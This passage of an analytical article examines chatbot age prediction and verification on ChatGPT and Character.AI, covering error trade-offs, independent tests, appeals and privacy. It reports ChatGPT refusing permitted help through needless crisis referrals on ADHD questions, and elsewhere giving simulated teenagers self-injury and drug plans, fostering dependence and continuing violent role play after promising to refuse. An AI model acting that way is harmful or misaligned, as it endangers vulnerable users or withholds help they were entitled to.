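No company has published comparable results by age for age prediction, and an average can hide large differences between ages. If a system had equal numbers of users aged 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, and missed 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 per cent of them respectively, it would miss 12 per cent overall, and half of those it missed would be 17. Most parents would presumably prefer it to a system that missed 12 per cent at every age, including about one 13-year-old in eight.

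Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose OpenAI lowered it, so that the system missed 6 per cent of minors instead of 12 but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of adults instead of 5. In the population of a billion users, the change would put an additional 6 million minors and 45 million adults into the teen experience, or 7.5 adults for each minor. Many of those adults would probably be 18, 19 or 20, because their estimates lie closest to the cut-off. The actual ratio depends on the model, and OpenAI has not disclosed it.

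Changes to a system's design can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed, and also tested a safety-filter model they had retrained to detect minors. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores, with the last column adjusted for a service where one user in ten is a minor.

| Version | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors' share of flagged users |
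|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10% | 6% | 62% |
| Without similar conversations, timing and other context | 8% | 14% | 42% |
| Without the rule that it must quote its evidence | 14% | 5% | 65% |
| Retrained safety filter | 47% | 6% | 49% |

Without the context, the system caught a few more minors but wrongly flagged more than twice as many adults. Without the rule about quotations, it wrongly flagged slightly fewer adults but missed more minors. Reducing one type of error does not always increase the other. The safety filter flagged about the same share of adults as the full system but missed five times as many minors, so a company with a poor model could help teenagers a great deal by building a better one, without restricting more adults.

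### What independent testers have found

In a Knight-Georgetown Institute assessment of age assurance methods, Rescorla and colleagues rated the accuracy of behavioural signals as "Unknown". They found little independent research on it. They wrote that reliable figures would require companies to share their data and algorithms with evaluators, or to test the systems themselves and let independent auditors check the results.

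The Australian trial is cited for the accuracy of facial estimation, but no comparable result from it is given for behavioural signals. The facial results can't be used instead, because a model that estimates age from topics and hours of use may be wrong about quite different people from one that uses skin and bone structure, even if both are unreliable near 18.

New accounts have no history to analyse, a source of error that Rescorla and colleagues identified and that no improvement in the model will remove. YouTube, for instance, gives its unrestricted version to anyone who claims to be 18 or over and later moves some of them to the restricted one. Until an account has enough history, the system misses every minor who lied about their age. A teenager can restart this period by opening a new account, so an error rate measured only on long-established accounts would be too low.

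Common Sense Media's September 2026 test of simulated minors is the most direct outside check of ChatGPT's system. Over seven days, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing permission and lifts from their parents. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen experience.

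This result is hard to reconcile with a 12 per cent miss rate, at least for accounts of this kind. If the system missed each account independently at that rate, it would miss all three only about once in 580 attempts. The accounts were not independent, since the same organisation ran them all in much the same way. Still, the most likely explanation is that the 12 per cent figure came from accounts with a longer history, and that a week of use is too little for the system to override an adult birth date.

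The test can't provide an error rate because it used only a handful of accounts, and the people typing were playing a part. It also included no ordinary adult users, so it doesn't show how many of them the system wrongly flags.

OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's wider assessment, which also covered crisis advice, parental alerts and study tools. The company told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards worked in practice. It specifically objected that much of the testing might have ended before parental controls were fully active. That could explain missing alerts to parents, but it does not apply to accounts that were registered to adults and had no parental controls to activate.

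Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protection of children, so readers may wonder whether it wanted the product to fail. However, Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that did the testing. The institute also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors before publication.

### Which users bear the errors

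The 35-year-old from the earlier examples can learn little about her own risk from an average error rate among adults. Suppose that one adult in ten, like her, regularly uses ChatGPT to help a child with homework, and that the system wrongly flags 32 per cent of these adults but only 2 per cent of the rest. The average error rate would be 5 per cent, but her risk would be 16 times that of adults outside her group.

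The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely for parents and teachers, whose chats are often about school. It may also hold for older people with youthful interests, whose age Zaman and Garimella's model often underestimated.

Researchers know more about unequal errors in facial age estimation. Rescorla and colleagues report that the software is more accurate for people with lighter skin. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, error rates were usually higher for women than for men. People with visible facial differences may also get inaccurate estimates, but there is little data on how the software performs for them.

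These inequalities affect age prediction indirectly, because a wrongly flagged adult may have to take a selfie to regain full access. If both systems are less accurate for the same group, the disadvantages multiply. For example, if the prediction wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the adults in one group and the selfie check then failed 5 per cent of those, one adult in 400 would be wrongly restricted by both. If the rates for another group were 10 and 20 per cent, it would be one in 50, eight times the proportion in the first group.

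No chatbot company appears to have published its age-prediction errors by sex, ethnicity, disability or first language. Measuring them would be difficult because the company would need to know the real ages of a large sample of users and which groups they belonged to. It could count the flagged adults who later prove their age, but that would leave out adults who accepted the restrictions, could not pass the check or stopped using the service. If adults in one group were less willing to send a selfie, errors affecting that group would look rarer than they are.

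Minors mistaken for adults are unlikely to be a random sample of teenagers. Besides occasional users and those who share a parent's account, they probably include many who hide their age to reach material that the teen experience restricts. A system that misses 12 per cent of minors could therefore miss a much larger share of those the restrictions were meant to protect.

Parents may not notice that their teenager's account has the adult settings. A parent who reads a chat in which ChatGPT acknowledges that the user is 13 could reasonably conclude that the teen protections are on. The account could also receive the advertisements that OpenAI means to keep from teenagers.

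## Should a chatbot treat an uncertain user as a minor?

A company that doesn't know a user's age can make two mistakes, and the better policy depends on how likely and how harmful each one is. Let q be the probability that the user is a minor, M the harm of missing a minor, and A the harm of restricting an adult. If the company leaves the account alone, the expected harm is qM. If it restricts the account, the expected harm is (1 − q)A. Restriction is therefore the better choice when

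qM > (1 − q)A, or equivalently q > A/(A + M).

The right-hand side is the ideal cut-off. If missing a minor is four times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of being under 18. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 per cent, and almost every uncertain user should get the teen experience.

### A new account with no history

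Suppose one user in ten is a minor and the company knows nothing else about a new account. Then q is 0.1, and restricting the account makes sense only if missing a minor is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult. If the company restricted 1,000 such accounts, it would restrict 900 adults to protect 100 minors.

A ratio of nine is easy to reach if restriction prevents even a few deaths. Suppose it prevents one death for every 100,000 minors, and each wrongly restricted adult spends ten minutes proving their age. A million new accounts would include 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and the adults would spend a total of 150,000 hours, or about 17 years, proving their age. Many people would accept that to save a teenager's life. If restriction prevented only one death per million minors, adults would spend about 171 years for each death prevented. Both death rates are invented,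 and nobody knows the real one.

A chatbot company usually has a stated birth date. In an earlier example, an adult birth date reduced the chance that an account belonged to a minor from 1 in 10 to 1 in 46. Treating that user as a minor would then make sense only if missing a minor were more than 45 times as bad as restricting an adult. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in has given no birth date, so the ratio stays near nine. This difference could justify OpenAI's policy, which appears to apply its default to logged-out visitors but accept an adult birth date on a new account.

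M is only the harm that the teen experience would prevent. If a 15-year-old would get the same bad advice in either version, mistaking him for an adult adds no harm. Suppose the adult version does the average minor 20 units of harm, and restricting an adult does one unit. If the teen experience prevents half of the harm to minors, M is 10 and the company should restrict the new account. If it prevents only a quarter, M is 5 and the company should not. M is lower still if the restrictions take away anything useful to minors. Some minors will also get around any age check, which lowers the benefit of every policy that relies on one.

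### When restriction means losing the whole product

If the teen experience does 1 unit of harm to an adult (A) and prevents 20 units of harm to a minor (M), the cut-off is about 5 per cent, so a new account with a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a minor gets the teen experience. If the company removed flagged users instead, it might do ten times as much harm to an adult and prevent twice as much harm to a minor, making A 10 and M 40. The cut-off would then rise to 20 per cent, and the same account should stay open.

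Minors also lose more from removal. Engadget reports OpenAI's claim that nearly 1.2 million teenagers used ChatGPT's interactive maths and science visuals in a single week. If losing such help, or moving to a worse service, cut M from 40 to 20, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

Common Sense Media nonetheless recommended something close to removal in October 2026. It asked OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safety features work, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as underage. Together, these measures would shut every unverified adult out of ChatGPT, which probably has about 900 million adult users. For the 35-year-old from the earlier examples, a long and mostly adult record might put q at 1 per cent. Closing her account would then make sense only if missing a minor were more than 99 times as bad as shutting out an adult until she verified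 her age. Common Sense Media does not estimate the burden its proposal would place on adults.

### The case for the default

The worst harms to minors are irreversible. In a 2025 test described in Fortune (2026), researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. When asked, it also wrote a suicide letter to a teenager's parents. A 13-year-old who acts on a plan for self-injury may never recover, whereas an adult who is refused a violent role play can have it once she proves her age.

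Mistaking an adult for a minor is also more likely to be corrected than mistaking a minor for an adult, because the adult is notified and has a reason to object. A missed minor gets no notice, and if he lied about his age, he has a reason to keep quiet. Errors against adults should therefore become rarer over time, while errors that expose minors can last for years. This argument depends on most adults being able to appeal successfully.

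A protective default also reaches families who never open the settings. Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for a safer internet for children, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. He considers it far more effective to start with the most protective setting and let a parent relax it. Golin was discussing children's accounts, but his point applies even more strongly to a 14-year-old who entered an adult birth date. That teenager's account probably has no linked parent, so a default may be the only protection the teenager gets.

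### Objections and replies

One objection is that adults bear most of the burden. Defenders can reply that the burden is light because an adult in the teen experience can still use ChatGPT for most purposes, but under the rules Altman described, a novelist working on a scene about suicide could lose help she pays for. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* praises OpenAI as unusually candid about its trade-offs. Altman's essay does acknowledge the burden on adults, but it doesn't estimate how large that burden is or how many adults would bear it.

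Some adults also cannot or will not verify their age. Suppose that of every ten wrongly flagged adults, nine verify and suffer one unit of harm each, while the tenth stays restricted and suffers 30. The average harm, A, is then (9 + 30) / 10 = 3.9 units, and the adult who stays restricted bears more than three-quarters of the total. A company can reduce this harm by offering more ways to prove age, but that would not help people who object to proving their age at all, so the default needs to be mild enough for them to live with permanently.

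Teenagers might also lose information they need. A 16-year-old who is afraid to ask his parents about sex or drugs could be worse off if ChatGPT refuses to discuss them. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's advice to teen accounts on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was generally suitable for their age. It also found that ChatGPT was sometimes too cautious, giving crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD when the organisation's clinical experts thought none of them called for any. A teenager who keeps getting such referrals may stop reading them and miss one he needs.

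Restrictions could also drive teenagers to less careful services. OpenAI uses a version of this argument to defend letting teenagers use ChatGPT at all. In Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI's Lauren Jonas said that AI tools need to be "by default safe" and that teenagers need safe places to use them. According to The Next Web's summary, she thinks teenagers will use AI either way. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is still a good argument against excluding minors.

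The argument that teenagers will switch to other services is weaker against restricting them than against banning them, because a teenager who can still get help with homework has less reason to leave. A teenager who mainly wants romantic role play may leave anyway. No study appears to have measured how many teenagers switch services after being restricted, or where they go.

Meetali Jain raised the most difficult objection when she argued, against Character.AI's ban, that an age limit does not help vulnerable adults, such as a lonely 19-year-old. Defenders can reply that a company can protect minors by default and still protect adults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on its newest flagship model, states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. But a company that has separated out its teenage users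 may feel freer to relax the rules for everyone else, as OpenAI planned to do with erotica. If it does, sorting users by age could leave the 19-year-old worse off than a single cautious product would.

### Does the teen experience reduce harm?

Treating uncertain users as minors is justified only if the teen experience protects minors better than the adult one. In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing tests of how well its models follow the rules for under-18s. The tests use some of the hardest conversations from real use, so the scores do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary chats.

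OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model used in ChatGPT, with its June predecessor. A score of 1 would mean that every response followed the rules. The score rose from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders and from 0.725 to 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The new model scored 0.987 on self-harm, slightly above the old one, but the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.937 to 0.921.

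OpenAI adds that none of the differences was statistically significant. A rise of 17 percentage points, as seen for eating disorders, would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent conversations per model, so either the test was very small or OpenAI used an unusually strict standard. About one in five responses to these difficult conversations still broke the rules on eating disorders.

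The Astra report, published in September, claims that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories and improved most in the two weakest. OpenAI had built the under-18 rules into a later stage of Astra's training and ran the tests with the under-18 protections switched on.

These results compare two different models, but M depends on the difference between the teen and adult settings of the same model. If Astra handles eating disorders better than Sol in both settings, a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult also benefits. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving Astra the same conversations in each setting and grading all the answers by the under-18 rules. It does not appear to have published such a test.

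Common Sense Media ran the largest independent test, sending more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the test's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
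|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages combine topics with very different results. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and from 88 to 77 per cent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for substance use. The later responses were also harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade level.

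Common Sense Media used teen accounts both before and after the August changes, so these figures do not show that the teen experience is worse than the adult one. Engadget calls the earlier version "the vanilla chatbot", but OpenAI already had special rules for teenagers before August. The test measures the effect of the August changes only roughly, because OpenAI also changed the underlying models. It released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, during the first test period, and Astra on 3 September, during the second. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of a new model from those of the new settings.

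ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role play in the test, both before and after the launch. It did not directly assist suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the clinical reviewers judged that much of what it wrote in crises was sound. This is a clear improvement on the behaviour the watchdog group found in 2025, although changes to ChatGPT for all users might explain much of it.

The newer rules about relationships seem to have had little effect. Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about subjects such as friendship and attachment before and after the launch, and most of the answers were functionally identical. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied in both periods, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also continued some violent role plays right after saying it would refuse them or keep them mild.

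Parental alerts performed poorly too. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but Common Sense Media said some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Torney and Radesky had warned at the launch, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

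Parental alerts add little to the case for treating uncertain users as minors, because a user who has claimed to be an adult rarely has a linked parent. Such a user would gain only the protections that work without one.

Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* quotes Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, who pointed out that the teen version leaves ChatGPT's long-term memory unrestricted unless a parent restricts it. He called the lack of automatic protections "a major gap in safety".

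Golin told Engadget that OpenAI's earlier restrictions on suicide, violence and drugs had failed or eroded over time, and that nothing holds the company to account when this happens. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted evidence that the new features work. Neither opposes protecting teenagers by default. In their launch-day article, Torney and Radesky called separate experiences for minors "the right direction".

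On this evidence, the teen experience probably protects minors from sexual role play, at least compared with an adult version that allows more of it. Its effect on crises and emotional dependence is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison with adult accounts. M is therefore uncertain for these two harms, which make the case for the default so strong.

### Alternatives to a single default

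A company could set a separate cut-off for each protection in the teen experience rather than one for all of them, since some protections barely affect adults while others burden them heavily. The values of A and M in this table are invented.

| Protection | A | M | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a crisis line when a user seems suicidal | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Not claiming to have feelings | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
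| Refusing violent role play | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Closing the account | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A new account with a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a minor would get only the first two protections. The cut-off for the first is so low that the company might as well give that protection to everyone.

Stronger protections for everyone need no age prediction, and nobody has to prove their age. They cover minors whom an age predictor would miss, as well as vulnerable adults such as a lonely 19-year-old. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update for all users raised the model's scores on the company's own tests from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. But this approach suits only protections that take away little that adults value. If OpenAI banned violent fiction for everyone, adult novelists would lose it too,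 even if the company was certain of their age.

A chatbot could instead restrict uncertain users only when they raise a high-risk topic. OpenAI has published policies that other developers can use to filter content for teenagers in real time. They cover six areas: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods. Under this approach, the 35-year-old could ask about algebra without restriction and would have to prove her age only if she wanted a violent role play.

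A filter on the six topics would spare most adults, but it would miss harms that build up through conversations that look harmless. A 14-year-old can become dependent on a chatbot while talking about football and school, without raising any of those topics. The filter therefore works best alongside rules for all users about how the chatbot presents itself.

A company could also ask users whether they are minors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new users are minors, half of the minors admit it, and every adult answers truthfully. The company would identify 50 minors without restricting any adults. Of the 950 users who say they are adults, 50, or about 5 per cent, are minors. Restricting all 950 would be justified only if missing a minor were more than 18 times as bad as restricting an adult.

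Asking users their age again could help when their words contradict the birth date on the account. When Common Sense Media's testers said they were 13, for example, ChatGPT could have asked whether that was true and applied the teen rules if they said yes. A novelist quoting a character could say no and carry on. A determined teenager could also say no, but the question would still identify teenagers who had entered a false birth date years earlier and no longer cared about hiding their age.

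The last option is to treat users as adults when the evidence is thin, and to restrict them only once it becomes stronger. This avoids making hundreds of millions of adults prove their age because the company knows too little about them. The weakness is that minors go unrestricted in the meantime. ChatGPT had not flagged Common Sense Media's simulated minors after a week of use.

The delay matters little if a 15-year-old spends his first week asking for recipes, but it could matter a great deal if he starts a sexual role play on the first evening. A company could therefore give new accounts the adult version for ordinary use and withhold the riskiest content until it has better evidence of the user's age.

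## How does a wrongly flagged adult regain full access?

An adult wrongly flagged as a minor on ChatGPT or Character.AI usually has to prove their age to Persona with a selfie, an identity document or both. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI explains how a user could successfully contest the prediction itself, for example by showing that the homework questions came from their child. Because the appeal depends on what the user can show to a camera, it is likely to work much better for a 35-year-old than for a 19-year-old.

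### From the notice to the result on ChatGPT

The 35-year-old from the earlier examples can respond to the email or the prompt in ChatGPT, or open her settings, choose "Account" and then "Age", and select "Verify age". This takes her to Persona. Depending on her country, Persona asks for a live selfie from a phone or webcam, a photo of a government ID, or both. OpenAI's examples of common IDs include passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. The ID must be valid and show her full name, date of birth and photograph, but she may cover its number.

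OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, but never the images. Presumably the date comes from a document and the estimate from a selfie. In January 2026, TechRadar described the result as a yes or no, so either OpenAI now receives more than it did then or that description was incomplete.

Age prediction stops once a user passes a check, so a wrongly flagged adult who passes won't be flagged again. This also makes some mistakes permanent, because a 17-year-old who passes the selfie check gets the adult experience and no later prediction will move him back.

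If the check fails, the teen protections may stay in place. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a user who cancels partway through may see a message to try again later. A message to contact support can mean the user has reached the limit on unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI does not disclose the limit, or what other evidence its support staff would accept. Where the law requires a check, as in Italy, a user who fails may also lose access to the account.

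### Who can verify at any time?

When OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, it promised that adults wrongly treated as minors would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age" with a selfie, which they could start at any time from their settings. OpenAI's current help page opens with a warning that the availability of verification "varies by account". A fault in the mobile apps has also been showing the "Verify age" option to people who cannot use it. OpenAI tells users to check their eligibility by opening the verification page in a web browser and seeing whether Persona's process starts.

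OpenAI now says that users aged 18 or older can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction moved their account from the adult experience into ChatGPT for Teens. Other users have to check whether the option is available to them. The 35-year-old can therefore verify whenever she likes, but a 40-year-old who mistyped his birth year as 2011 at sign-up has no such assurance, although the January promise, read literally, covered him too. ChatGPT put him in the teen experience at once, so no prediction moved him there, and he cannot edit his date of birth in the settings.

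OpenAI has also changed its advice to people who are turning 18. It is gradually introducing a feature that automatically moves them to the adult experience. An earlier version of *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* told users without this feature that they could still verify their age "at any time". OpenAI has since removed that sentence and added "Not every account has a Verify age option".

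Part of the change is harmless, because accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult do not need the option. But OpenAI does not say which other accounts lack it or why. An 18-year-old whose account offers neither the automatic move nor verification would have to contact support.

### Character.AI asks for a selfie first

Character.AI built its age model in-house, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The model assesses an account before the user has to do anything, so only flagged users need to appeal.

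PiunikaWeb (2025) described the next steps, citing a Character.AI employee's Reddit post. The user sends Persona a selfie, and Persona asks for a government document only if it cannot confidently judge the user's age from the photo. The option to verify is under "Advanced" in the settings. According to PiunikaWeb, users who think they are in the wrong age bracket can also submit a support ticket.

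In *Verifying Age*, Persona recommends this order to its customers, advising them to start with methods that demand little of the user, such as a selfie, and to ask for a document only when necessary. This spares many adults from showing a document. However, Rescorla and colleagues argue that letting users choose a method protects their privacy better than making them try several in a fixed order. On Character.AI, an adult who would rather show a driving licence than have software analyse her face apparently has to send a selfie anyway.

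OpenAI is less clear about the order of its checks. It says the method depends on the country, but doesn't say whether Persona will accept an identity document from someone whose selfie check has just failed. A 19-year-old's appeal may depend on this.

### What users complained about

About a week before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, some adults received warnings that they would lose access. Cubbins, a writer for PiunikaWeb, described a paying subscriber, born in 2007, who gave their age as 18. Another adult received the verification pop-up but could not find the settings tab for it. Users tried logging out, clearing website data and updating the app, but the option still did not appear.

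A community moderator referred these adults to a support article, which explained that Character.AI was introducing the feature gradually and that users who had not seen the pop-up did not need to act yet. This did little to reassure those who had been warned that chat would end in a week. Character.AI may have sent the same reminder to many accounts, so some of these adults may not have been flagged. Cubbins suggested that they test this by using the app for two hours without a break. Minors had a time limit by then, so anyone who could continue was probably not being treated as a minor.

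ChatGPT users complained mainly about what they had to hand over to prove their age. In November 2025, one subscriber asked why paying by credit card did not already prove they were an adult, PiunikaWeb reported. After the January launch, ChatGPT again placed adult subscribers in the teen experience. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

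These posts show that some adults could not find a way to appeal, but not how many. One of the November complaints about ChatGPT got hundreds of upvotes, but many may have come from people OpenAI had never flagged.

The subscriber's question about credit cards is reasonable. Google and the messaging service Discord both accept a credit card as proof of age, and Discord also accepts a passport stored in Google Wallet. A 15-year-old can borrow a parent's card, but he can also ask an older friend to take the selfie for him, so a card need not be much worse than a selfie unless the company compares the face with a document.

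### Why a selfie works badly just over 18

Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by a few years. An error of that size can make the software classify an 18-year-old as a minor, though it hardly matters for a 35-year-old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software in a scenario called Challenge 25, where anyone who appears to be under 25 must pass a further check. The false positive rate in this test measures how often the software judges people close to 17 to be at least 25.

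The best facial age estimation software has improved quickly. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, presented NIST's first results in May 2024. Biometric Update reported that false positive rates then ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 per cent across products from six developers. Its article *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in a later NIST update was 1.7 per cent, give or take one percentage point.

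These figures measure how well the software keeps minors out, not how many adults it refuses. Software that estimated everyone's age as 24 would have a false positive rate of zero and would refuse every adult. An adult who appeals needs the software to have a low false negative rate, which NIST defines as the share of people of a given age whom the software estimates to be younger than the threshold.

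An invented example shows how the two rates conflict. Suppose the software is right on average, its errors follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of its estimates fall within three years of the true age. The table shows what happens to people who have just turned the age given, depending on the minimum estimated age needed to pass.

| Person | Must look 18 | Must look 21 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
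| 17-year-old passes | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 18-year-old fails | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 21-year-old fails | 16% | 50% | 91% |
| 25-year-old fails | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 35-year-old fails | Almost never | Almost never | 0.04% |

No threshold in the table works well for both 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds. A company that wants to keep 17-year-olds out has to refuse nearly all 18-year-olds and many people in their early twenties. Real software has the same problem. In the Australian trial, Yoti's product rejected more than half of 18-year-olds even with the threshold at 18. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI appears to have disclosed the threshold Persona uses for its customers.

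Age estimation can't be as effective as a document check at letting 18-year-olds in, because a date of birth separates them from 17-year-olds exactly. Patrick Grother, who leads biometric testing at NIST, has suggested that estimation could be as effective as checking the date of birth on a document, which may be true for keeping minors out when everyone has to look 25.

Repeated attempts give minors more chances to pass. If a 17-year-old had a 9 per cent chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, he would have a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Photos of the same face are not independent, but better lighting or another angle could still change the result. OpenAI therefore has good reason to limit unsuccessful attempts, although the limit will also stop many 18-year-olds.

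The errors also tend to be larger for women and for people with darker skin. Biometric Update reported in its article on the later NIST results that demographic differences were shrinking, but they could still matter for an appeal. Suppose that, in the example above, two-thirds of the estimates for one group fell within four years of the true age rather than three. With the threshold at 21, the software would then refuse 16 per cent of the group's 25-year-olds instead of 9 per cent. It would also accept 16 per cent of the group's 17-year-olds, so minors in that group would get less protection too.

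Age prediction, like a selfie check, is likely to make most of its mistakes near 18. The adults it is most likely to flag are therefore also the least likely to pass a selfie check, so it is important to offer them a document check if the selfie fails.

Suppose a company wrongly flags 1,000 adults, of whom 300 are aged 18 to 20, and all of them appeal. A selfie check clears 20 per cent of the younger group and 95 per cent of the rest, which leaves 275 people locked out. If 80 per cent of those can and will show a document, 55 adults remain locked out, and 48 of them are aged 18 to 20.

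### Adults who cannot appeal

An adult without a valid photo document has to rely on the selfie. This may work for a 50-year-old whose passport has expired, but a 19-year-old who has never held a passport or driving licence could fail the selfie and have nothing else to offer. Neither company's published procedure includes other evidence, such as a bank record or an employer's statement.

OpenAI tells people without a camera to use another device, and people who cannot take a selfie to use a government document. But OpenAI also says that Persona checks the document by comparing its photo with the user's selfie, and in some countries Persona may ask for both a document and a selfie. A disabled user who cannot hold a phone steady or keep her face in the frame might therefore fail even with a valid passport.

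Other adults have a camera and a passport but refuse to share a selfie or a photo of the passport. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days, which may persuade some of them, but not those who object to sending the images at all. Adults who refuse lose more on Character.AI, where they can't use open-ended chat, than on ChatGPT.

Eligible users can also run into technical faults. OpenAI acknowledges that the verification screen in the Android app sometimes closes before the user finishes. It advises users to update the app and browser, allow camera access and, if the screen still closes, verify in a web browser. This advice is reasonable, but users who mistake the fault for a failed check may not know to follow it.

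### What a fair appeal needs

For an appeal to be fair, the company should at least tell users that it has restricted them, give a reason they can dispute, decide quickly and have a person review cases that the software cannot settle. The table compares what each company has published, or users have reported, about its appeals.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Email and a prompt when the account moves | Notifications, but some warnings in November 2025 may have gone to users it had not flagged |
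| Reasons | General examples of signals | General description of signals |
| Speed | "Fast" appeal promised in January 2026; no time limit for support | No time limit found in its published procedure |
| Human review | Users can contact support; no promised review of other evidence | Users can submit a support ticket; no promised review of other evidence |

OpenAI gives the best notice, although it describes no warning before the restrictions begin. It does notify users about a week before a teenager's account is due to move to the adult experience, and it sends a reminder. The difference is defensible, because a week's warning before adding protections would leave a real 14-year-old without them for another week. Character.AI's warnings in November 2025 were worse, because some recipients could not tell whether the company had flagged them or how to respond.

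Neither company appears to tell users why they were flagged. This matters most to people without a passport, since someone who has one can get the flag reversed without knowing why the system made a mistake. If OpenAI told the 35-year-old that her account contained a lot of school homework, she could reply that she has a son. A broad reason such as "school-related topics" would reveal little more to teenagers than OpenAI already publishes.

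Neither company appears to publish how long appeals take. A successful check with Persona may take only minutes, but a user whose check fails will probably wait longer for support. A week's wait would inconvenience most ChatGPT users, who can keep asking questions in the meantime, but it would leave a Character.AI user without open-ended chat. Character.AI therefore has more reason to set a deadline for appeals, and to restore access temporarily if it misses the deadline and has only weak evidence that the user is a minor.

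Both companies are weakest on human review. OpenAI has shown that it can consider other evidence. In November 2025, it corrected the age of a subscriber who emailed to say that their Google account was more than 18 years old. But one case does not establish a procedure, and another user with the same evidence could not know whether to expect the same result. OpenAI could publish a list of acceptable alternatives and have trained staff assess them. Teenagers would sometimes fool reviewers, since they can borrow a parent's old account as easily as a parent's card. Reviewers could make this harder by asking for two independent pieces of evidence, such as an old email account and several years of payments in the user's own name. An 18-year-old would also struggle to provide these and might still need a document.

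## What privacy do users give up?

Age prediction and age verification reduce privacy in different ways. Prediction systems analyse how everyone who has not verified their age uses the chatbot, including what they talk about. Verification collects an image of the face or an identity document, but only from the smaller group who appeal or choose to verify in advance.

### What prediction analyses

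Conversation topics can reveal intimate facts even without the text of the conversations. A stranger who saw only that a woman's topics over a month were pregnancy, divorce and debt would know a lot about her. OpenAI lists general topics among the signals it uses to predict age but has not disclosed how detailed those topics are.

OpenAI's privacy policies don't establish whether it estimates age from full conversations. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives age estimation as one example of a broad purpose that also includes obeying the law and preventing harm. The policy lists nine kinds of data for that purpose as a whole, including account details, device information, usage records, and users' own prompts and uploaded files. The list leaves room for OpenAI to use full conversations this way, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI does so.

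OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Many US state privacy laws treat health information as sensitive. Read strictly, this restriction would prevent OpenAI from using users' questions about puberty or menopause as evidence of age, although such questions would be among the most informative. OpenAI does not explain how the restriction applies to age prediction.

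OpenAI would hold most of this data anyway. Rescorla and colleagues note that large services estimate age from behaviour they already record for other reasons, though users may not expect this use. The argument that the company already has the data is weaker for Character.AI, whose model also uses third-party data. PiunikaWeb reports that the company says its age model does not require additional personal data. Users may not have to supply anything more, but Character.AI can still obtain information about them that it did not have before.

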